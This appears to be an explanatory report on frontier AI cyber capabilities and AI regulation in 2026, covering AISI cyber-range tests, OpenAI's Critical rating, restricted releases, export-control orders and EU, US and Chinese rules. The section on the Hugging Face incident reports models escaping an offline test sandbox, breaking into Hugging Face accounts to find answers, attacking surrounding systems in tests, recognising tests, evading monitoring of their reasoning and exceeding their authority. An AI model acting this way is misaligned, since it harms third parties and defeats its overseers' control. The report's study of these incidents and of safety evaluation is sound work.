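Repair is often the slow part of dealing with a security flaw. In 2026, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web systems use. Programmers had corrected the underlying error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version. Updated versions came out only after OpenAI reported the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

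### Simulated attacks

The most detailed public measurements of models' cyber capabilities come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from surveying a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's multi-step network attack test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The test therefore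 showed that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended network that it had already entered.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated the rate of progress. The researchers took a set of shorter hacking tasks and measured each task's length by the time a human expert would need. They then estimated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and fitted an exponential curve to the best models' results.

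In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is about 2.8-fold growth a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly 6-fold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend.

These estimates are rough. Only six tasks lasted eight hours or more, and AISI had timed people on just over a third of the full set, using expert guesses for the rest. Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, so the tests could no longer measure its limit. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable, so the results understate what the models can do.

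Other researchers have found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time for software tasks is 4.2 months. The similar estimates strengthen the evidence for rapid growth, and the comparable pace in software supports the view that coding and hacking skill improve together.

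By December 2026, models had also solved a much harder range.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
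| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted route to a takeover. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models could find their own route through its network, which security experts had reviewed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

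The result still falls well short of an attack on a real, well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security team, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the network may have been more secure than many real company networks.

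The price may matter as much as the success rate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so an attacker with similar access could try a thousand comparable networks for about $168,000. A company with access to the model could test its own network for the same price per run, but it would need enough staff to repair the flaws the model found.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI rates the risks of its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. On 1 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

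- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when a person gives it only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in browser software that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. With experts directing the assessment, it found and combined new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

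Those examples show exceptional skill, but they cover fewer systems than the "many" in the first condition. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, up from Sol's 14%, and 39% on hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI's rating therefore seems to lean towards caution, which is sensible when rating a model too low could give criminals a powerful tool. The Zero Energy result, three months later, made the rating look more justified.

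### Restricted release

A developer that wants to sell a model's coding skill but keep its hacking skill from criminals can restrict the whole model or only some of its functions. Anthropic first restricted a whole model, Mythos Preview, which it considered too powerful for general release when it announced the model on 7 April (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Two months later, it launched a public model, Fable 5, with safeguards that limited certain cyber tasks.

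OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions. It began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after the Critical rating, and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Only a small group of testers could use those functions at first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with stricter limits. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

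The model refuses 91.5% of such requests but complies with about one in twelve, so OpenAI also monitors accounts and conversations. This monitoring makes the model less useful to honest customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that false alarms could stop long tasks unrelated to security. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November with even tighter limits, which OpenAI acknowledged would hinder some legitimate security research.

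Restricting a model's functions limits who can use an ability but does not necessarily slow the research that produced it. The value of the restriction depends on how soon the same ability appears elsewhere. AISI found that the best open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the frontier in cyber skill. The gap had narrowed when AISI later tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two newer open-weight models. If the gap were now six months, an open-weight model could match Astra's September abilities by about March 2027. Theft of Astra's weights could make the restriction ineffective sooner.

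Restricted release therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare. The delay helps defenders who can use the models during that time, but a small company or foreign hospital that can't join a trusted-user programme may benefit little.

### The June 2026 access order

Companies can restrict their models voluntarily, but governments can also order restrictions. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter.

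The department relied on its export-control powers. It had used them for years to restrict chips, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order to Anthropic as the first known use of its kind. The order could apply to people inside the United States because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export.

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers (Kahn, Fortune, 2026). Its older models remained available.

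According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's cyber functions. The company called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received a detailed written explanation. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports Anthropic's argument that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument has some force, because a model that refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests also has safeguards that people can get around.

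In a statement quoted by EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. The June order had few of those qualities. The government and the company were already in dispute, since the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). That dispute makes it harder for outsiders to judge how much the decision was based on the model's abilities.

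The suspension seems to have ended within about seven weeks, since Fortune included Fable in a comparison of model prices in July. The precedent may last longer. Developers now know that the government can take their newest product off the market over a weekend, and foreign customers know that they can lose access without having done anything wrong. Both have a reason to prepare alternatives, and the obvious one for foreign customers is an open-weight model.

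### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems and got onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, looking for information that would help with the test. They accessed a limited set of data and several accounts, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian news report.

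Some of the tasks were deliberately unsolvable, which helps explain why the models looked for answers elsewhere. Training can reward a model for reaching a goal without teaching it which methods are off limits. The incident differed from ordinary misuse because limits on customers would not have prevented it. A model with these skills can be dangerous inside the company before its release, so a developer may have to slow training as well as sales.

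OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August while it isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. Anthropic made a smaller change that summer. It announced in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

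OpenAI then tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour by giving models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Astra on a similar measure.

Zero is a good result, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's blog commentary on OpenAI's safety report for those models, describes GPT-6 Astra as already highly aware of being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

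In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet, exposing weaknesses that OpenAI then repaired. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

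Both of OpenAI's pauses have therefore ended, but the evidence that it has solved the problem comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October. Laws that require outside audits could make such checks routine.

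The incidents also affected the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model. In internal tests, it hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### A few weeks or a different path

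The pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, slowed progress only slightly. If models' cyber skill normally doubles every 4.7 months and did not improve at all during the pauses, it would have ended up about 11% lower than without them. That probably overstates the loss, because the first pause covered only some of OpenAI's training. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also caused only a short delay. Customers who might have had it in October got GPT-6.2 Astra roughly two to seven weeks later, at a developer price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra.

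Some costs continue after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs computing power equal to about 20% of the use it monitors. If that applied to all the company's computing, 120 units would do the work that 100 did before. With effective compute growing 11.25 times a year, as in the estimate from Genewein and colleagues, the resulting delay would be

ln(1.2) ÷ ln(11.25) ≈ 0.075 years

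This delay is about four weeks. It happens only once because growth continues from the slightly lower level. The delay is probably shorter than that, since only part of OpenAI's computing needs the monitoring.

Such delays could still add up. OpenAI's two pauses came about two months apart, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If stronger models cause more serious incidents, later pauses may last longer. Competition discourages long pauses, which is one reason executives who called for a slowdown wanted it to cover the whole industry.

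The change in who can use a model's full abilities looks more lasting than the delays. Until 2026, paying customers could usually expect nearly all of a new model's abilities. OpenAI limited most customers to part of what Astra can do, and it did the same with GPT-6.2. Governments and selected security companies can now use abilities that others don't get for months. Research has also shifted a little, because developers have to spend more on isolation, monitoring and training models to respect limits. But OpenAI is still building general agents, and these events gave it no strong reason to return to narrow systems.

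### When danger speeds development

Cyber danger can also be an argument for developing AI faster. Attackers will probably have today's best cyber capabilities within months, whatever any one developer does. Defenders who get a stronger model first can find and repair flaws before then, but they will need an even stronger one when the attackers catch up. On this view, a country that slows its best developers leaves its own networks exposed.

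Governments and companies already act on part of this argument. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes testing frontier models in the defence of British government systems. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, "including defending against other models". Its September pause is good evidence that strong models are useful for defence, because its own agents found weaknesses the company had missed.

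The argument supports giving defenders early access more strongly than it supports building faster. If defenders' models are six months ahead of attackers', they have six months to prepare, whether cyber skill doubles every eight months or every 4.7. At the faster rate, their models would be about 2.4 times as skilled as the attackers' instead of 1.7 times, but defenders would also have to repair more newly discovered flaws in the same six months.

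Much defensive work doesn't require a newer model. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to repair flaws within hours, remove unnecessary internet access and take offline any old systems they can't protect. He acknowledged that none of this was new. A better way of finding flaws is unlikely to protect an organisation that has gone years without following this advice.

Developers' own safeguards further weaken the case for speed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra as a more capable model than GPT-6 Astra, but says its tighter limits make it less useful for permitted cybersecurity work. An ordinary company's security team may therefore have got more help from GPT-6 Astra, released in September, than from its stronger successor, released in November.

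## How laws and rules change what gets built

OpenAI chose the limits on GPT-6.2 Astra itself and could loosen them without a change in the law. A law can make such limits compulsory for every developer and can also govern decisions companies make long before a release. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have regulated different stages of a model's development and use. The stage they choose largely determines whether a rule slows AI down, changes what companies build or changes who can use it.

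### Where a rule can act

| Point of action | Example | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Limits on chip sales or on copyrighted training data | Speed, and who can compete |
| Training | Compulsory risk assessment for large training runs | Direction, at some cost in speed |
| Release | Government testing before launch | Distribution |
| Use | A ban on emotion recognition at work | Direction |
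| Liability after harm | Damages for a company that an AI agent has hacked | Direction, and speed if the risk is large |

Rules on inputs, such as export controls on chips, are the least selective, because a developer without enough chips trains smaller models whether it wants them for medicine or for hacking. Rules on training are more selective. A developer that has to test for dangerous abilities and reduce them spends some of its staff time and compute on that work and ends up with a somewhat different model.

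A release rule applies after most of the research is done. If a government delays a finished model's release by 30 days, customers have to wait, but the developer can start training the next model during the delay. It may even use the finished model to help, unless the rule also restricts internal use.

Rules that restrict a particular use of AI shrink or close the market for that use, so companies have less reason to build products for it. These rules do little to slow research on a general model that has many other markets.

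Liability law lets developers decide how careful to be, without seeking permission first, but can make them pay for harm that results. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. In the United States, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that would make developers and operators liable when their AI agents hack someone. Such laws work best for harms that a court can trace to one company and that the company can afford to pay for.

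### A training run on either side of the line

Several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. They use compute because a developer can calculate it before training a model, when a regulator can't yet know how dangerous the model will be. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

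A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each weight and each token of training text. Take two invented models with 100 billion weights each. Model A trains on 16 trillion tokens and model B on 17 trillion:

A: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴

B: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵

Model A costs about $13.5 million to train and model B about $14.3 million, using H100 chips that run at 40% of their top speed and rent for $2 an hour. Their abilities would be almost the same, but their legal duties differ greatly.

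| Duty under the EU's AI Act | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the European Commission within two weeks | No | Yes |
| Test the model, including with simulated attacks | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack | No | Yes |

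The developer of model B could avoid the extra duties by stopping training a trillion tokens earlier. The threshold isn't absolute, because that developer can try to persuade the Commission that model B poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add model A to the list if its abilities justify it.

Better algorithms weaken the EU's compute threshold every year. Negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If training has become three times as efficient each year since then, a developer can now reach the same performance with 27 times less compute, or about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. At the higher rate that Genewein and colleagues cite, sixfold a year, the developer needs 216 times less. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek's V3 was already close to the frontier with only about a third of the threshold compute. It uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion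 tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues, or about 64-fold in three years. Lawmakers would have to keep raising a compute threshold to cover only the leading models, but keep lowering it to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, so no single threshold can do both for long.

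Compute at the time of use is a further problem for laws that count training compute, because a model can often do better if it works on a question for longer, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests. The limit in those tests was 100 million tokens. Producing that many takes a model the size of A roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/480,000 of its training compute. A customer can therefore get a large gain in ability from an amount of compute that would barely change the training total, even if the law counted it. Distillation also lets a small model acquire abilities that someone else paid to develop.

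A compute threshold is still a useful first filter. It is easy to check, developers know before training whether a model will cross it, and it exempts thousands of small companies. It works better when regulators can also include models below the threshold based on test results, as the European Commission can.

### The rules in December 2026

| Regime | What it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
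| EU, general-purpose models | All such models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation and, above the threshold, testing and incident reports | Binding, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk uses | Hiring, credit, medical devices and others | Risk management, data quality, human oversight | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety plans, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
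| New York | Large developers of such models | Similar, with faster incident reports | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Frontier developers | Safety audits as well | Enacted |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Voluntary |
| China | Public services that generate content | Security assessment, registration, content tests | In force since 2023 |

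### Europe enforces one half of its law and delays the other

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026. Since then it has also been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

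The Commission's AI Office began enforcement by asking developers for information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many of their agents had escaped from test environments and which incidents had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This limits any duty to report, since developers can't report escapes they haven't noticed.

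The other half of the law concerns high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and most of it was due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed it because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisors. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company therefore has a reason to launch a hiring tool before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement.

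### American states act while Washington relies on promises

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and protects employees who disclose dangers. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law sets no minimum safety level for models. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

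The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then called a Utah bill by a Republican legislator "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one based on notifying the people affected. It did so before any court had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026, covers the dispute). But only Congress can override state laws outright, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

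Federal rules for frontier models are mostly voluntary. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for 30 days before release. He had withdrawn an earlier version over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing (Pillsbury, 2026), but the government still restricted sales without it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models.

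In August the White House agreed the details of the review with the leading companies but decided not to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs them from the accounts of people familiar with the talks. The review covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though officials have not clearly defined either term. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. The agreement may also limit how a company's own staff use a model during the review, which would close the gap in release rules described above.

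Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the summer's hacking incidents. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI as a whole. The companies promised four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check that monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

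The accord contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". It could still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the FTC's ongoing investigations of several AI companies. The accord's main weakness is that competition can weaken companies' commitment to it, as it weakened Anthropic's pause commitment.

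### Congress after the November elections

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill with the most developed support is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and would require independent audits and incident reports. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", a far stronger power than any in the state laws described above.

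The elections have already led to proposed changes to the bill. Its original text would bar states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Her version also adds audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November.

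Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or about 31 votes beyond the Democrats' own in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strict AI law in 2027 would therefore need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which makes a modest law on audits and incident reports more likely than the bans some Democrats propose.

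### China registers services and tests their answers

Since August 2023, China has required public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, its internet regulator. Companies must keep out content that threatens state power or contradicts "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must test for this with at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

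China's registration rules for public AI services are closer to a licensing system than anything in Europe or the United States. They mainly affect what models will talk about and which services reach the Chinese public, since unregistered ones can't legally do so. They don't cover research or products for foreign customers. A Chinese company can train a very capable model without registering it, so the rules probably do little to slow progress towards general AI.

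### Which rules favour narrow systems

Rules based on the model apply almost entirely to general systems. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If AlphaFold took a hundred-thousandth of that, its training compute was about 50,000 times below the EU's threshold.

Rules based on use apply to narrow and general systems alike. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have the same duties under European law in 2028 whether it trained a small model for that purpose or adapted a general one. Compliance may be easier for the maker of the narrow system, who can test a fixed set of inputs and outputs, while a general model may respond to an unusual CV in ways nobody thought to check. But a company that works only in hiring can't spread the cost of compliance over other markets.

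Europe's newest ban targets one use of AI but can also force changes to general models. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. The ban covers any app built for this purpose, but it covers a general image model only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the model lacks safeguards that reliably prevent it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a line in the terms of use would probably not be a sufficient safeguard.

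So far these rules have hardly moved companies towards narrow AI. In Europe the rules on models are in force and the main rules on uses aren't, which should favour narrow systems slightly. But testing and paperwork are a small expense next to the cost of training a frontier model and the revenue a company expects from it. Strict liability or a ban on certain combinations of abilities, as in Aguirre's proposal, would change companies' incentives much more.

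### What researchers have measured

Delayed releases are the most visible effect of European rules. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. European customers waited nearly three months longer than Americans for OpenAI's video generator Sora, and about five months longer for Apple's AI features on the iPhone. These delays affected the distribution of products that already existed. They are also poor evidence about the AI Act, because Bard's delay came from privacy questions, Apple blamed EU competition law, and companies have other reasons to launch at home first.

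Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for most of April 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the withdrawal as a natural experiment, studying more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around blocks rose at the same time. When one country alone restricts a popular online service, many users may evade the restriction within days.

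Estimates of compliance costs vary with what they count. In 2021, the European Commission expected the AI Act's high-risk rules to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for checking that it complied. The Brussels think tank CEPS put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. That setup cost would be minor for a company that sells a thousand systems, but it would exceed the price of the product for a start-up with one customer. Both the Commission and CEPS made their forecasts before the law was finalized. The American trade group CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035, an estimate that depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

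The best measurements come from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, and Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States before and after. Relative to American firms, European technology firms had 17.6% fewer deals, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. If both effects applied across the board, total investment would have fallen by half:

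(1 − 0.176) × (1 − 0.396) ≈ 0.50

The study covered only the first months, when investors were least sure what the law meant. Another team, led by Rebecca Janssen, found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store left after the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half.

These results apply only partly to AI. The GDPR covered nearly every app that handled personal data, many of them made by tiny firms. The duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations apply to a small number of developers that spend far more on computing than on lawyers, so a comparable fall in investment is unlikely. The high-risk rules are more like the GDPR because they will reach many small companies from 2027. Nobody can measure their effect yet, and some of it may have come early if investors have already avoided the affected fields.

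### Does regulation hand the lead to a rival?

Trump's withdrawal of his first draft order shows how much weight this worry carries in Washington. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three premises:

1. A lead gained by moving faster lasts long enough to matter.
2. Safety rules slow developers substantially, so removing them produces such a lead.
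3. The lead makes a country safer, even after counting the dangers that the rules would have reduced.

If all three premises are true, a country that fears its rival should remove its safety rules. Abiri, a law professor in Shenzhen, accepts that AI raises real security problems but rejects all three.

He disputes the claim that leads last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The figure comes from a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, and such votes can converge because both models have become good enough for ordinary questions. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models lag by an average of seven months is a better measure, and that lag hadn't clearly narrowed. Short leads can also support the opposite conclusion, since a rule that delays American developers by eight months would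 erase a seven-month lead.

The size of the slowdown therefore matters most. Suppose that safety duties use up 5% of a developer's effective compute, which grows 11.25-fold a year. The developer falls behind by

ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln(11.25) ≈ 0.021 years

or about eight days. Even if it also waited 30 days for a government review before each release, it would keep most of a seven-month lead. A long halt is different. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. If setting up the agency took a year and China didn't pause as well, Chinese developers could plausibly catch up. The argument is weak against the laws now in force but much stronger against that bill.

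Abiri goes further, arguing that good rules often speed up innovation because clear duties remove uncertainty about liability. His main analogy is environmental law, which he credits with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. He also cites a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That finding is better evidence that regulation needn't be ruinous than that it helps. His statement that investment flows towards regulated markets fits badly with the GDPR studies and with the concentration of AI investment in the United States.

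Abiri is most persuasive on the third premise. A developer that skips security work to go faster makes its model easier to steal, so its rival may benefit from the faster progress. A model that helps a terrorist make a weapon endangers the country that built it as well as others. If both powers drop their safeguards for fear of each other, neither gains much of a lead and both face more danger, which is the outcome Abiri's title describes.

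The Regulation Sacrifice also tends to assume that the rival has no rules. Chinese developers must test and register their public services before launch, and China has stayed close behind anyway. American and European rules could still become stricter than China's. An agreement would then help keep them in place, but the precedents are discouraging. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) contrasts the binding treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons with the mostly informal arrangements for computer networks and automation, where governments saw less urgency and feared giving up an advantage.

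### How rules can speed adoption

A buyer often can't tell a good AI product from a bad one. Suppose that a diagnostic tool is worth €100,000 to a hospital if it works and costs it €300,000 in mistakes if it doesn't, and that 30% of the tools on sale are faulty. Buying one has an expected value of

0.7 × €100,000 − 0.3 × €300,000 = −€20,000

so the hospital buys nothing, even though most of the tools are good. If compulsory testing cuts the faulty share to 10% and adds €20,000 to the price, the expected value becomes

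0.9 × €100,000 − 0.1 × €300,000 − €20,000 = €40,000

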